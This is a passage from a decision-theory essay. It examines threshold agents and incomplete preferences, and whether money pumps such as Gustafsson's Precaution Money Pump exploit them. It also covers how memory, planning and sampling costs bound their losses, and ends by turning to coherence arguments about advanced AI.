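| Axiom that fails | transitivity | completeness |

The agent's choices among these three options can't show which description is right. Imagine a program that compares two options and picks one at random if neither wins. It behaves the same whether a comparison without a winner returns "equal" or "no answer". Gustafsson similarly points out that relabeling all of an ordinary maximizer's indifferences as gaps makes its preferences incomplete but doesn't make it easier to exploit.

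Whether we call threshold indifference a gap affects which arguments apply. The tie-breaking and dominance principles both rely on the agent's indifference, so neither applies across a gap. If gaps separate Middle from High and Low, the pumps that rely on these principles fail, and a critic needs a pump against incomplete preferences instead. But redescribing an agent's preferences cannot protect it from a trader, so we need a difference in what the agent does.

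### Improving one option slightly

The usual way to tell a preference gap from indifference is to make one of the options slightly better or worse. Someone who is indifferent between two identical bus tickets will prefer whichever comes with a free coffee, but someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange may still have no preference when the apple comes with a cent. Gustafsson counts a lack of preference as a gap if it would survive some sourings, meaning changes that make one option slightly worse, and as indifference if every souring would produce a preference. The philosopher Joseph Raz identified values that cannot be compared in much the same way.

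Philosophers use this test to argue against completeness, in what is called the argument from small improvement. Suppose an agent prefers neither X nor Y to the other. It prefers X⁺, an improved version of X, to X, but it does not prefer X⁺ to Y. If it were indifferent between X and Y, transitivity would require it to prefer X⁺ to Y. Its preferences must therefore have a gap between X and Y.

Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, objects that this reasoning works only for someone who already has a reason to trust transitivity more than completeness. Someone who starts from completeness can instead conclude that transitivity fails, because the agent has X⁺ ≻ X, X ~ Y and Y ~ X⁺. High, Middle and Low fit this pattern, with High as X⁺, Middle as Y and Low as X. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, describe the small improvement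 argument as one of three with the same conclusion. They find that none of the three need cast doubt on the possibility of rational choice and that, if anything, the arguments raise a problem for it only when preferences are complete.

If we test a threshold agent by improving Middle by 0.1, it still has no preference between the improved Middle and High. But it also has no preference between the original Middle and the improved one, so we have learned only that 0.1 is too little for it to notice. A fair test needs a change that the agent notices, and the result then depends on which option we change.

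- Make High worse by 1.1, so that it is worth 0.1. The agent prefers the original High to this version, but has no preference between this version and Middle, because they differ by only 0.5.
- Make Middle worse by 1.1, so that it is worth −0.5. The agent now prefers High, which is worth 1.7 more.

With a constant threshold, this asymmetry always identifies the more valuable option. Suppose the agent prefers X to a souring X⁻, but does not rank X⁻ against Y. Then X⁻ is more than δ below X, and Y is at most δ above X⁻, so Y is worth less than X. If two options have exactly the same value, any noticeable souring of one makes the agent prefer the other. The test therefore shows that the agent values High above Middle, although it does not act on this when choosing between them.

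Gustafsson mentions but does not adopt a stricter definition of equality from the philosopher John Broome, on which two things are equally good if neither is better and every third thing compares in the same way with both. Two options pass this test when they are level in the agent's trace, so High and Middle fail it. Gustafsson wants to argue that indifference should be transitive, and so avoids a similar definition for preferences, which would make it transitive by definition.

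### The Precaution Money Pump

The person in the earlier example has no preference between any version of a music job and any version of a law job. They hold an offer of the music job, and would rather have either job without a fee than the same job with one.

In the simplest pump against this person, a trader offers the law job in exchange for the music job, and then offers the music job back for $20. The person's preferences allow both trades, which together cost them $20. But this pump is non-forcing, and Gustafsson thinks a rational person would refuse the first trade, because accepting it cannot lead to anything they prefer to the music job and might lead to something worse.

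Gustafsson turns this caution into a general rule. The results of an option are those that the agent could reach from it through later choices that are not irrational. It is irrational to choose X over Y if some result of X is worse than some result of Y, and no result of Y is worse than any result of X.

The rule protects the agent from the simple pump, but the Precaution Money Pump exploits it. The trader announces four offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the trading.

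| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | music job, with a fee of $20 | offer 2 |
| 2 | music job, with a fee of $40 | offer 3 |
| 3 | law job, with no fee | offer 4 |
| 4 | law job, with a fee of $20 | music job, with no fee |

The person can keep the music job without paying anything by refusing all four offers. We work backwards from the last offer to see what they will do instead.

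- **Offer 4.** They have no preference between the law job with a $20 fee and the music job with none, so they might accept or refuse.
- **Offer 3.** Accepting gives them the law job with no fee. Refusing might lead to the law job with a fee, which is worse, or to the music job, which is not better. The cautious choice is to accept.
- **Offer 2.** Accepting gives them the music job with a $40 fee, and refusing leads to the law job. They have no preference, so they might do either.
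- **Offer 1.** Accepting gives them the music job with a $20 fee. Refusing might lead to the music job with a $40 fee, which is worse, or to the law job, which is not better. They accept, and pay $20 for a job they already had.

Gustafsson adds that a longer series of offers could take a large sum from the person if small differences in money never make them prefer one job to the other.

The argument depends on these premises:

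- The agent uses foresight, at least at points it can reach without choosing irrationally.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- Only the options still available matter to a choice. Those that the agent has already refused do not.
- The agent should follow the cautious rule. Gustafsson derives the part of it that the pump needs from the previous premise and three others: it is irrational to refuse something and then end with a souring of it, an irrational series of choices contains an irrational choice (unless the fault lies in the agent's preferences or beliefs), and what makes a choice rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later.
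- Such a series of offers is possible, and preferences that force an irrational choice in one possible situation are irrational in all situations.
- A gap survives some souring of at least one of the two options. This is true by stipulation.
- If a gap survives some souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other.

Many readers will object to the cautious rule. The person could refuse all four offers, or take the law job at the third, without acting against any preference. If they are certain they would refuse the fourth offer, they seem to have no reason to fear it. Gustafsson replies that the argument for caution does not depend on what the agent expects to do. A policy could remove the danger only by making it irrational to accept the fourth offer, and that would conflict with the premise that refused options do not matter. Some philosophers reject that premise and recommend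 policies that take refused options into account.

### Why a threshold agent escapes

A threshold agent does not need to dispute caution. Suppose A is the music job, B is the law job, and A⁻ and B⁻ are the same jobs with a $20 fee. The pump requires the "two plus two" pattern, in which A ≻ A⁻ and B ≻ B⁻, but neither A nor A⁻ is ranked against B or B⁻. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, define interval orders by a condition that excludes this pattern. In terms of strict preference, the condition is that if A ≻ A⁻ and B ≻ B⁻, then A ≻ B⁻ or B ≻ A⁻.

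Either of these extra preferences stops the pump, even if the agent has no preference between A and B themselves:

- If A ≻ B⁻, the agent would refuse the fourth offer and keep A. By refusing the first two offers, it is therefore sure to end with A or B and no fee. The cautious rule now tells it to refuse both, because A is better than A with a fee, and B is not worse.
- If B ≻ A⁻ but the agent does not prefer A to B⁻, it would still take B at the third offer. It can foresee this, and it prefers B to A with either fee, so it refuses the first two offers.

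Suppose a threshold agent holds High and the trader uses Middle as the other option. The agent would notice a fee worth 1.1, but Middle with that fee is worth −0.5, so the agent would keep High at the fourth offer and has no reason to pay at the first. With a fee worth 0.1, the agent has no preference between paying and not paying, so its preferences don't require it to pay.

The last premise, about symmetry, fails. Gustafsson defends it by saying that a gap reflects some perplexity about how two options compare, and that if this perplexity persists after a souring of one option, it should also persist after a souring of the other. This is plausible for the music job and the law job, but High and Middle involve no such perplexity, because High is simply worth 0.6 more than Middle. Gustafsson considers a different exception, in which someone cannot compare existing with never having existed,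 and nothing could make never having existed worse. Gustafsson sets this case aside because never having existed is not a possible outcome of any decision a person might face. That reason does not apply to threshold agents, whose options are ordinary.

Gustafsson's reply addresses cases like the traveller whose indifference between Austin and Boston survives adding a dollar to the price of Boston. Whether the pump works on this traveller depends on whether they would prefer a free trip to Boston to a one-dollar trip to Austin. If they prefer a free trip to Austin to a one-dollar trip there, the threshold model requires them to have that preference too. Without it, the four trips form two plus two, and Gustafsson's reply succeeds against them.

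### Exact accounts and coarse comparisons

An ordinary purchasing program could be such an agent. Suppose it buys computing capacity from one of two suppliers. It knows their prices to the cent but can only roughly estimate which service will suit its work. If either supplier quotes both $100 and $101 for the same service, the program takes the lower quote. It has no preference between the suppliers, and a one-dollar difference doesn't give it one. The two suppliers at the two prices form the two-plus-two pattern, so if the program accepts Gustafsson's premises, a trader can charge it a dollar to keep the supplier it has.

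The dollar affects the program's comparison of two quotes from the same supplier because the uncertain quality of the service is the same in both. Accounting for such shared uncertainty can change a buyer's preferences, as with the house in the photographs, which is worth between 0 and 4.5. A fee worth 0.1 moves the range to between −0.1 and 4.4. A buyer who compares whole ranges has no preference between paying the fee and not paying it, because the ranges overlap. Another buyer reasons that the fee lowers the value by exactly 0.1 whatever the house is worth, and prefers not to pay. Both buyers know equally little about the house, but the first buyer's preferences are an interval order and the second's need not be.

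When dealing with money, much software should behave like the second buyer. Programs usually record money, time and storage as exact numbers, and subtracting one number from another takes almost no computation, so it would be odd for a program to overlook a lost cent in its own accounts.

But exact records are not enough, because the program also has to recognize when two offers differ only in price. If it scores each offer separately and ignores small differences between scores, the uncertainty the offers share doesn't cancel out. The program is then a threshold agent, even though it records both prices to the cent. Exact records also cover only some of what matters. The program might track every cent but fail to detect a slight loss of clarity in a report, even when comparing the two versions directly. A trader could use the Precaution Money Pump to take money from this program, but not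 to make its reports slightly less clear.

Exact accounts don't protect against non-forcing pumps either. If the buying program follows the permissive rule, a trader can move it back and forth between the suppliers and add a dollar each time.

### Representing a gap with several utility functions

No single utility function with a threshold fits the person choosing between music and law, but a set of utility functions does. The person has a preference only when all the functions in the set agree. In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published the standard theorem about such sets, in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. It drops completeness and keeps transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. An agent that satisfies these conditions has a set U of utility functions such that

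X ≽ Y exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u in U.

If U contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility. For the two jobs, two functions are enough.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Music job | 10 | 5 |
| Music job with a fee | 9 | 4 |
| Law job | 5 | 10 |
| Law job with a fee | 4 | 9 |

Both functions rank each job above the same job with a fee. They give different rankings for every comparison between the music job and the law job, so the person has no preference there.

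The philosopher Włodek Rabinowicz uses a similar model, with a set of rankings, to challenge one of the premises behind caution. In the simple pump, the second function supports exchanging the music job for the law job, and the first function supports paying to change back. But both functions rank the final result below the music job with no fee, so making both trades is a mistake. Rabinowicz concludes that a series of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. Gustafsson answers that the agent would then never have guidance against completing the series from the fact that it is irrational.

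Sets of utility functions cannot represent intransitive indifference, because if every function ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then every function ranks X at least as high as Z. Bosi and colleagues therefore propose functions that each cover only some of the options. For High, Middle and Low, one function could cover only High and Low and give High the larger value. A second could give equal values to High and Middle, and a third could do the same for Middle and Low.

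If we treat the unranked pairs as gaps, however, an ordinary set of two utility functions can represent these preferences. Both assign 1.2 to High and 0 to Low, but one assigns 2 to Middle and the other assigns −1. Both therefore rank High above Low, while one ranks Middle above both and the other ranks it below both. Choices among these three options can't distinguish a threshold agent from an agent with a set of utility functions, so we have to offer gambles to tell them apart.

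### Diluting both options

The second test starts from a strict preference, such as High ≻ Low, and mixes both options with the same third outcome. This shrinks the difference in expected utility but doesn't change its sign. If every utility function in a set ranks High above Low, then every function also ranks the gamble containing High above the one containing Low, however small the chance of getting High or Low. For example, if each option is replaced by a coin toss that yields the original option on heads and Middle on tails, an agent with a threshold of 1 loses its preference, but an agent with a set of utility functions keeps it.

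An agent with a set of utility functions is undecided about what the outcomes are worth. When an outcome becomes less likely, its possible advantages and disadvantages shrink in proportion, so an option that was better under every function is still better under every function. A threshold agent ignores differences below a fixed size, so it can lose its preference for an option when the advantage shrinks.

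For agents like those in Nakamura's theorem, dilution removes a preference only if the third outcome is hard to value, so a tester should use something like the photographed house. An agent that compares ranges will lose its preference once the house is likely enough in both gambles, but an agent with a set of utility functions will keep its preference because each function gives the house the same value in both gambles.

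Some agents respond to souring like an agent with a set of utilities, and to dilution like a threshold agent. Suppose the buying program counts every cent when it compares two quotes from the same supplier, but ignores differences of $50 or less between suppliers. It prefers a supplier whose offer is worth $60 more. But if each offer goes through only on heads, and the program gets the same substitute on tails, the advantage falls to $30 and the preference disappears. This program violates independence and also has the two-plus-two pattern. The more general version of Koida's model allows such preferences.

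| Agent | Prefers an option to the same option with a cent deducted? | Keeps its preferences however much we dilute them? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant threshold | no, if the threshold is larger than a cent | no |
| A range of values for each option | only if the range is narrower than a cent | only if it values the third outcome exactly |
| Exact accounts, with a fixed margin between unlike goods | yes | not between unlike goods |
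| Set of utility functions | yes | yes |

Only the last two kinds of agent can have the preferences that the Precaution Money Pump requires. Dilution does not distinguish them from the threshold agents, so a trader looking for someone to exploit would learn more from the first test.

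## Can planning or memory protect a threshold agent?

Planning and memory can each protect a threshold agent from all but small losses. An agent that remembers the options it has turned down ends within one threshold of the best of them. An agent that works through a known series of offers in advance ends within one threshold of the best outcome it could have reached. These guarantees weaken if the agent forgets, if it looks only a few offers ahead, or if it must give something up before it knows what it can have instead.

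### Never settling for less than what was refused

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed that agents with preferential gaps follow a policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one they have already turned down. Swapping an item away counts as turning it down. A threshold agent can follow this policy too, because it doesn't depend on whether the agent's ties are gaps or indifferences.

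Suppose the agent can either keep High or give it up for a choice between Middle and Low. Without the policy, it might give up High, because it has no preference between High and Middle, and then take Low, because it has no preference between Middle and Low, losing 1.2 in total. With the policy, if it gives up High, it can't take Low, so it takes Middle and loses 0.6.

The policy also stops the agent from repeatedly trading for less and less valuable items. An agent that holds an item worth 10 may swap it for one worth 9.4. The next offer is worth 8.8, which is strictly worse than the original item, so the agent refuses it and every lower offer.

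The total loss never exceeds δ, however many offers there are. Let X be the most valuable option that the agent has turned down, and F what it finally holds. Under the policy, the agent does not strictly prefer X to F, so

u(X) ≤ u(F) + δ, and therefore u(X) − u(F) ≤ δ.

If the agent also accepts every offer the policy allows, it climbs the ladder on which each gain of 0.6 unlocks the next. Unlike an agent that considers only the current swap, it can accept every such gain without accepting two such losses in a row.

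When thresholds vary, the loss can be as large as the combined widths of two ranges. The owner of the best surveyed house, worth between 4 and 4.5, may swap it for the house in the photographs, worth between 0 and 4.5. If that house is worth 0, the owner has lost at least 4. The policy then rules out a swap for the middle surveyed house, because that house is strictly worse than the best one, even though the swap would recover part of the loss.

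### Why the policy never conflicts with a preference

Thornley proved that an agent can follow the policy without acting against any strict preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it uses foresight. Suppose the agent first chooses between taking A and continuing, and if it continues, it then chooses between B and C.

1. An agent with foresight goes on only if at least one of B and C is not strictly worse than A. Otherwise it would take A.
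2. The policy could conflict with a preference only by ruling out whichever of B and C the agent prefers. Suppose it rules out B, because A ≻ B, and the agent prefers B to C.
3. Then A ≻ B ≻ C, so A ≻ C by transitivity. Both B and C are strictly worse than A, which contradicts the first step.

The same reasoning works with more options. Suppose the policy allows P and the agent prefers Q to P. If the policy ruled out Q because of some X ≻ Q, then X ≻ Q ≻ P, so it would rule out P too. Anything the agent prefers to an allowed option is therefore also allowed. As long as one allowed option remains, the agent can choose an allowed option to which it prefers no other available option.

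A threshold agent whose preferences form a semiorder or interval order satisfies the first assumption, because strict preference is transitive in both. An agent that applies its threshold outcome by outcome may violate it. Suppose such an agent has the cycle G1 ≻ G2 ≻ G3 ≻ G1, turns down G1, and then has to choose between G2 and G3. The policy rules out G2, so the agent must take G3, although it strictly prefers G2.

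The other two assumptions ensure that at least one allowed option remains. They are unnecessary in ordinary trading, where an agent that refuses an offer keeps what it has. Its current holding was allowed when the agent acquired it, and stays allowed because the agent never refuses anything it strictly prefers to that holding. So the agent can follow the policy without knowing what the trader will offer next. Knowledge and foresight matter when the agent has to give something up before it sees the alternatives, like a person who resigns before looking for another job.

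### Petersen's theorem

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops this idea into a general theorem. An agent is invulnerable, in Petersen's sense, if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain when its preferences merely permit it to do so. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. At each point, the agent identifies the plans that are acceptable given its preferences, then picks any one that no other acceptable plan strictly beat at an earlier point.

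The theorem requires that the agent's preferences stay the same over time, and that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. If the agent also knows the whole decision tree (the diagram of every choice it might face), and the tree has no chance events, the rule leads only to outcomes that were acceptable at the start. This holds whether the agent picks a new plan at each point or reasons backwards from the end. If the tree does have chance events, the result still holds for the agent that reasons backwards, but it holds for the agent that replans only if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

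Threshold agents violate the condition on cycles if their ties are indifferences, because then Low ≽ Middle ≽ High ≻ Low. Petersen's rule builds on one from Bradley (2015), which discards every option that is strictly worse than another, then every option that is indifferent to a discarded one, and so on. From High, Middle and Low, it discards Low, then Middle, then High, and leaves nothing to choose. Bradley proved that the rule is sure to leave an option only if preferences contain no such cycle. If the ties are gaps, however, the rule discards only Low, and the theorem applies.

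The economist Michael Mandler gives a reason to treat the ties as gaps. His *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (2009) argues that a series of trades can distinguish indifference from a gap, though no single choice can. Trades between indifferent options never lead to a worse outcome, while trades across gaps may. His *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (2025) therefore calls two options indifferent only if they compare in the same way with every other option. High and Middle fail this test and Broome's similar one. Trading Middle for Low is harmless on its own, but harmful after trading High for Middle.

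Even on this reading, the results about chance do not carry over to an agent with a constant threshold, because Petersen represents preferences with a set of utility functions. Suppose the agent will choose between High and Low if a fair coin lands heads, and will get Middle if it lands tails. The plan to take Low is worth 0.3 and the plan to take High is worth 0.9, so both are acceptable before the toss. After heads, the agent strictly prefers High and abandons the plan to take Low. The change does the agent no harm, but it conflicts with Petersen's theorem, on which a plan acceptable at the start stays acceptable.

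Thornley's policy also needs restating for choices that involve chance. An agent might reasonably give up High for a coin toss between outcomes worth 3 and 0. If it gets 0, it is left with something strictly worse than High and can't avoid that. The policy must therefore compare gambles as they stood before the toss.

Invulnerability also doesn't rule out every dominated strategy. An agent with a threshold of 1 might pay a fee worth 0.6 for something it could have kept for free. Petersen's definition allows this because the agent doesn't strictly prefer keeping it for free, but paying is still a dominated strategy. The policy stops such fees from adding up to more than the threshold, but it doesn't prevent the first one.

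### Should rejected options matter?

Gustafsson would object that the policy violates Decision-Tree Separability, his premise that options already refused do not matter to a choice. When the agent holds the item worth 9.4 and can swap it for the one worth 8.8, it can no longer get the item worth 10. It has no preference between the two items it can have, so taking one is no more irrational than taking the other. Refusing the swap because of the lost item would mean treating a sunk cost as a reason.

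This is part of a wider case against resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan that one would not follow if one had not adopted it. Gustafsson considers several ways to do this:

- **Acting against one's preferences.** This is irrational at the moment of choice, because the preferences already include everything the agent cares about.
- **Changing one's preferences to fit the plan.** If an agent has to do this to escape a pump, there was something wrong with the original preferences.
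- **Making oneself unable to deviate.** This adds an option that was not in the original problem, and a trader could make it too expensive to use.
- **Caring about keeping to the plan.** The bare fact that one adopted a plan gives no reason to follow it once the reasons for adopting it have gone.

Thornley's policy is closest to what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, under which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. Gustafsson grants that this approach never requires acting against a preference, and that it would block the Precaution Money Pump if rationality required agents to follow it. But he sees nothing irrational in abandoning a plan when the agent has no preference either way.

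The economist Mark Machina defended looking back with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about who gets the treat, but prefers to toss a coin. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, although the same two outcomes are available as before. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from simply giving it to her. The threshold agent has no such concern, so it needs a different defence for looking back.

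One defence of the Conservative Approach is that an agent can follow it without being rationally required to. Gustafsson says that the approach conflicts with separability only if it is a requirement of rationality, so an agent that simply happens to break its ties this way does not violate separability. The coherence argument is a prediction about what capable agents will do, and an agent that reliably follows the approach will not slide from 10 to 4, even if sliding would have been just as rational.

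A better defence, for an agent with a constant threshold, is that the rejected option is evidence about the value of the remaining ones. The agent prefers the item worth 10 to the one worth 8.8, but not to the one worth 9.4, so its trace ranks 9.4 above 8.8. The comparison would work equally well if the agent had only imagined the item worth 10. The agent is therefore using the lost item to compare the remaining ones, and the charge about sunk costs doesn't apply. The charge is stronger against the person choosing between music and law, because their preferences do not imply that the law job is better than the music job with a fee.

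### Planning without looking back

A threshold agent can also protect itself without violating separability by combining foresight with Gustafsson's own cautious rule, which rejects an option that could turn out worse than another and could not turn out better. An agent that can keep High, or go on to Middle or Low, therefore keeps High, because going on might lead to Low, which is strictly worse, and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to High.

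In any finite tree that the agent knows completely and that has no chance events, this rule brings the agent within δ of the best outcome. We can show this in two steps, working backwards from the final choices.

**The results that the rule allows never differ by more than δ.** Suppose this holds for the results of each of two options separately, and the rule allows both options. If some result x of the first exceeds some result y of the second by more than δ, the rule allows the second only if it has a result y′ that exceeds some result x′ of the first by more than δ. Adding the two differences gives

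(x − y) + (y′ − x′) > 2δ.

But the left side equals (x − x′) + (y′ − y). Each bracket is the difference between two results of the same option, so the sum is at most 2δ and this cannot happen.

**The rule always allows the best outcome.** It could reject the option that leads there only if another option had a result more than δ above one of the first option's results. But the first option's results are all within δ of the best outcome, so the other result would have to be better than the best outcome, which is impossible.

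On a ladder with ten steps of 0.6, the agent therefore ends with 5.4 or 6. The first step of the proof also works for strict preferences in any interval order, because interval orders exclude the "two plus two" pattern. An agent whose preferences contain that pattern has no such guarantee, and the Precaution Money Pump still works on it. The dispute about resolute choice therefore matters much more for agents with such gaps than for threshold agents, which can accept separability and still avoid large losses.

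### When search or memory is limited

The guarantee from planning depends on searching the whole tree, which a bounded agent may be unable to do. Thirty offers that the agent can accept or refuse give more than a billion possible sequences of choices. A partial search can fail badly. Suppose the offers of 9.4, 8.8, 8.2 and so on continue until the agent refuses one. The agent looks a fixed number of offers ahead, as if the series ended there, and accepts whenever the cautious rule allows.

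- **Two offers ahead.** Accepting 9.4 might lead to 8.8, which is strictly worse than 10, so the agent refuses.
- **Three offers ahead.** The agent predicts that after accepting 9.4 it would refuse the next offer, for the reason just given. The choice seems to be between 10 and 9.4, so it accepts. Another offer then comes into view, and it reasons in the same way again. It loses without limit.

Looking further ahead has made this agent worse off. Looking two offers ahead doesn't protect it either, because a trader can reduce the steps to 0.5, and then neither of the next two offers is strictly worse than what the agent holds.

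Thornley's policy requires much less computation, since the agent only has to compare each offer with what it has turned down. But the agent needs memory, and remembering only recent items is not enough. If it remembers the last nine items it gave up, a trader can offer a series of trades that each lower the value by 0.1. Each offer is then worth exactly 1 less than the oldest item the agent remembers, which is too small a difference to notice, so the trades can continue indefinitely. In general, an agent that remembers its last m items can lose an unlimited amount through steps of δ/(m + 1) or less.

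Remembering one well-chosen option is enough to prevent this. Suppose the agent keeps its original holding as a benchmark, replaces it only when it turns down something strictly better, and refuses anything strictly worse than the benchmark or its current holding. It never ends more than δ below where it started. It may end up to 2δ below the best option it has turned down, because it can forget an option slightly better than the benchmark. For example, it could go from 10 to 10.9, 10.2, 9.5 and 9.1, with 10 as its benchmark throughout. An agent that remembered 10.9 would have stopped at 10.2.

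If the agent loses its benchmark between trading sessions, the limit applies to each session separately. A trader who takes 0.6 per session will have taken 6 after ten sessions. The agent could avoid this by accepting only strict improvements. *The Rationality of Choice* (Mandler 2025) recommends this policy as protection from harm, but an agent that followed it would never climb the ladder.

Unknown offers are a problem for planning, but they are a problem for the memory policy only when the agent can't keep what it has. Suppose the agent gives up High expecting to get Middle, then finds it can get only Low or something worth −0.6. Both are strictly worse than High, so it can't follow the policy. An ordinary maximizer could make a similar mistake, for example by giving up High because it falsely expected something slightly better. Petersen makes the same point about agents that discover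 new branches of the tree as they go. The guarantee still holds as long as the new branches contain no new outcomes. Otherwise, the agent may learn that it has already missed a chance at something better, but this can also happen to an agent with complete preferences.

### Does the policy amount to a complete ranking?

The choices of an agent that follows the policy depend on its history. After giving up the item worth 10, it refuses to swap the item worth 9.4 for one worth 8.8, though it could have accepted that swap if it had started with the 9.4 item. An observer who saw only the refusal might conclude that the agent prefers the 9.4 item. Such refusals might accumulate until the agent acts exactly as if it ranked everything.

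Petersen argues that in a known tree this is not a real change, because the agent could have chosen any acceptable plan at the start. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards either. Once it starts towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. A commenter replied that the mule's initial freedom matters little in practice, because from its first step it behaves as if its preferences were complete.

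Petersen proves a limit on how far the rule can fill in an agent's preferences when new outcomes keep appearing. The proof assumes that if the agent can compare X with Y, and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. A threshold agent violates this assumption because it can compare Low with High, and High with an option worth −0.5, but not Low with that option. The limit therefore does not apply to it, and as the agent remembers more options, its refusals may follow the order of the options' values more closely.

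## Why do bounded agents have thresholds, and would pressure to avoid losses remove them?

Agents have thresholds because precise comparison is either beyond them or takes too much effort. Pressure to avoid losses should narrow thresholds but will rarely remove them, because halving a threshold takes about four times as much measurement, and each halving gains less than the one before. An agent can usually avoid losses with less effort by changing what it does when it can't tell two options apart.

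### Where thresholds come from

Luce's coffee drinker has a threshold because the sense of taste is limited. Brain noise has a similar effect. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) describes utility as brain activity that drives choice. All neural processes are noisy, so people sometimes choose wrongly, and mistakes are most likely when two options are close in value. *Evolution of utilities* (2011) adds that evolution can make pleasures only so large or so small. An animal that must fit many outcomes into a limited range will value some of them almost equally.

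Computers store numbers with finite precision. A common 16-bit format, for example, can represent only multiples of one half between 512 and 1,024, so it stores both 1,000.1 and 1,000.2 as 1,000. Rounding by itself leaves indifference transitive, as with Voorhoeve and Binmore's voltmeter. But rounding errors build up in long calculations, so programmers often treat two results as equal if they differ by less than some tolerance. A program that compares values this way has semiorder preferences, with the tolerance as its threshold.

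An agent may also be able to detect a difference but find that doing so isn't worth the effort. *Evolution of similarity judgements in intertemporal choice* (Adriani and Sonderegger, 2014) studies this as a trade-off in how well evolution equips people to distinguish between prizes or dates.

### Measuring a small difference

Suppose an agent estimates an option's value by simulating what would happen n times and averaging the results. Single results vary around the true value with a standard deviation of σ, so the average has a standard error of σ/√n. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). If the agent acts on a difference only when it exceeds two standard errors, it mistakes noise for a real difference about 5% of the time. To detect a difference of d, it needs

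d > 2σ√(2/n), which means n > 8σ²/d².

With σ = 10, detecting a difference of 1 takes more than 800 samples per option, and detecting a difference of 0.5 takes more than 3,200. Solving the formula for the difference gives the agent's threshold, δ = σ√(8/n).

This threshold is not sharp, because with 800 samples per option the standard error of the difference is 0.5. An agent that took fresh samples for every comparison would notice about 66% of the time that High is better than Low, and about 21% of the time that High is better than Middle. If it stored its estimates instead, it would prefer A to B exactly when A's estimate was more than 1 above B's. Its preferences would then form a semiorder, although some of the estimates would be wrong.

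The agent could instead always take the option with the higher estimate. Between High and Middle, it would then pick High about 88% of the time, which is much better than tossing a coin. Requiring a lead of two standard errors is more useful when someone else selects the offers. Suppose a trader knows the true values and offers only swaps that lose the agent 0.6. If the agent accepts whenever the swap looks better on fresh estimates, it accepts about 115 of every 1,000 offers and loses about 69 in total. If it requires a lead of two standard errors, it accepts fewer than one in 1,000, but it also refuses about 79% of swaps that would gain it 0.6.

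### When to stop measuring

Suppose taking 6,400 samples uses up one unit of value, and the agent tosses a coin when it doesn't notice a difference. The coin picks the worse option half the time, so the expected loss is half the difference, or at most δ/2. If we treat the threshold as sharp, the losses are as follows.

| Threshold | Samples for both options | Cost of sampling | Largest expected loss from the coin toss | Total |
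|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 6,400 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The total is lowest when the threshold is 1, so a more precise agent would be worse off. For example, the agent could notice that High is better than Middle by taking about 2,840 more samples. But it would lose 0.44 by taking them, and gain only 0.3 by choosing High every time instead of tossing a coin.

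These are the hardest cases, in which the difference is just below the threshold. If the differences an agent meets are spread evenly between 0 and 10, halving its threshold from 1 to 0.5 gains it less than 0.02 per choice on average, while the extra sampling loses it 0.75. An agent that takes the higher estimate when it can't be sure gains even less from further sampling.

The best threshold depends on the cost of a sample, c, and on the number of times the agent will use the comparison, k. The total cost is kδ/2 + 16cσ²/δ², which is lowest when

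δ = 4(cσ²/k)^(1/3).

If each sample takes one-eighth the resources, or the agent can use the same comparison eight times, the best threshold halves. It reaches zero only if samples take no resources or the agent can use the comparison infinitely often.

### Is this agent a maximizer after all?

One could object that an agent that sets its threshold this way is maximizing expected utility if we count the effort of thinking. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022) models choice this way, with an agent that maximizes expected utility minus an information cost. If we know that cost, we can infer the agent's utility function from its choices, up to a term that doesn't affect them.

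One reply is that the agent can never finish calculating its best threshold. The calculation requires σ, which the agent can only estimate from samples. Deciding how many samples to take also takes time and depends on quantities the agent doesn't know. Eventually it must stop and follow a rule that it has not shown to be the best.

A defender can answer that a rough guess at the threshold is good enough. In the example above, a threshold of 0.8 has a total cost of 0.79, close to the minimum of 0.75. Or perhaps designers or natural selection set the rule, so the agent never has to think about it. Both answers are reasonable, but in the first case the agent only approximately maximizes, and in the second another process with limited resources has to find the rule.

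Another reply is that the objection makes expected utility theory empty. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that any behaviour can count as maximizing expected utility. Suppose an agent pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. We can say that it values a banana above an apple at the first trade, a carrot above a banana at the second, and an apple above a carrot at the third. If we may also set the burden of thinking to fit the agent's behaviour, even less could count against the theory.

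The theory does make predictions if we measure the resources used in computation independently, for instance by counting a program's operations. For example, it predicts that the threshold halves when each operation takes one-eighth of the resources. But it still predicts that the agent has a threshold. The agent's preferences among the options themselves still form a semiorder, and the permissive rule still exposes it to unlimited losses.

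### Does the agent have a reason to change?

Levine (2026) argues in *Math for AI safety* that money pumps make agents with cyclic preferences poorer, so competition may favour agents that look like maximizers, even if nobody designed them that way. Levine also calls the classical theory's assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback. Threshold agents have no cycle of strict preferences, so competition can put pressure on them only through smaller losses and missed gains.

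The research group AI Impacts describes the pressure as a "coherence force" that may often be too weak to matter. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, says that something like four conditions must hold before an agent changes itself:

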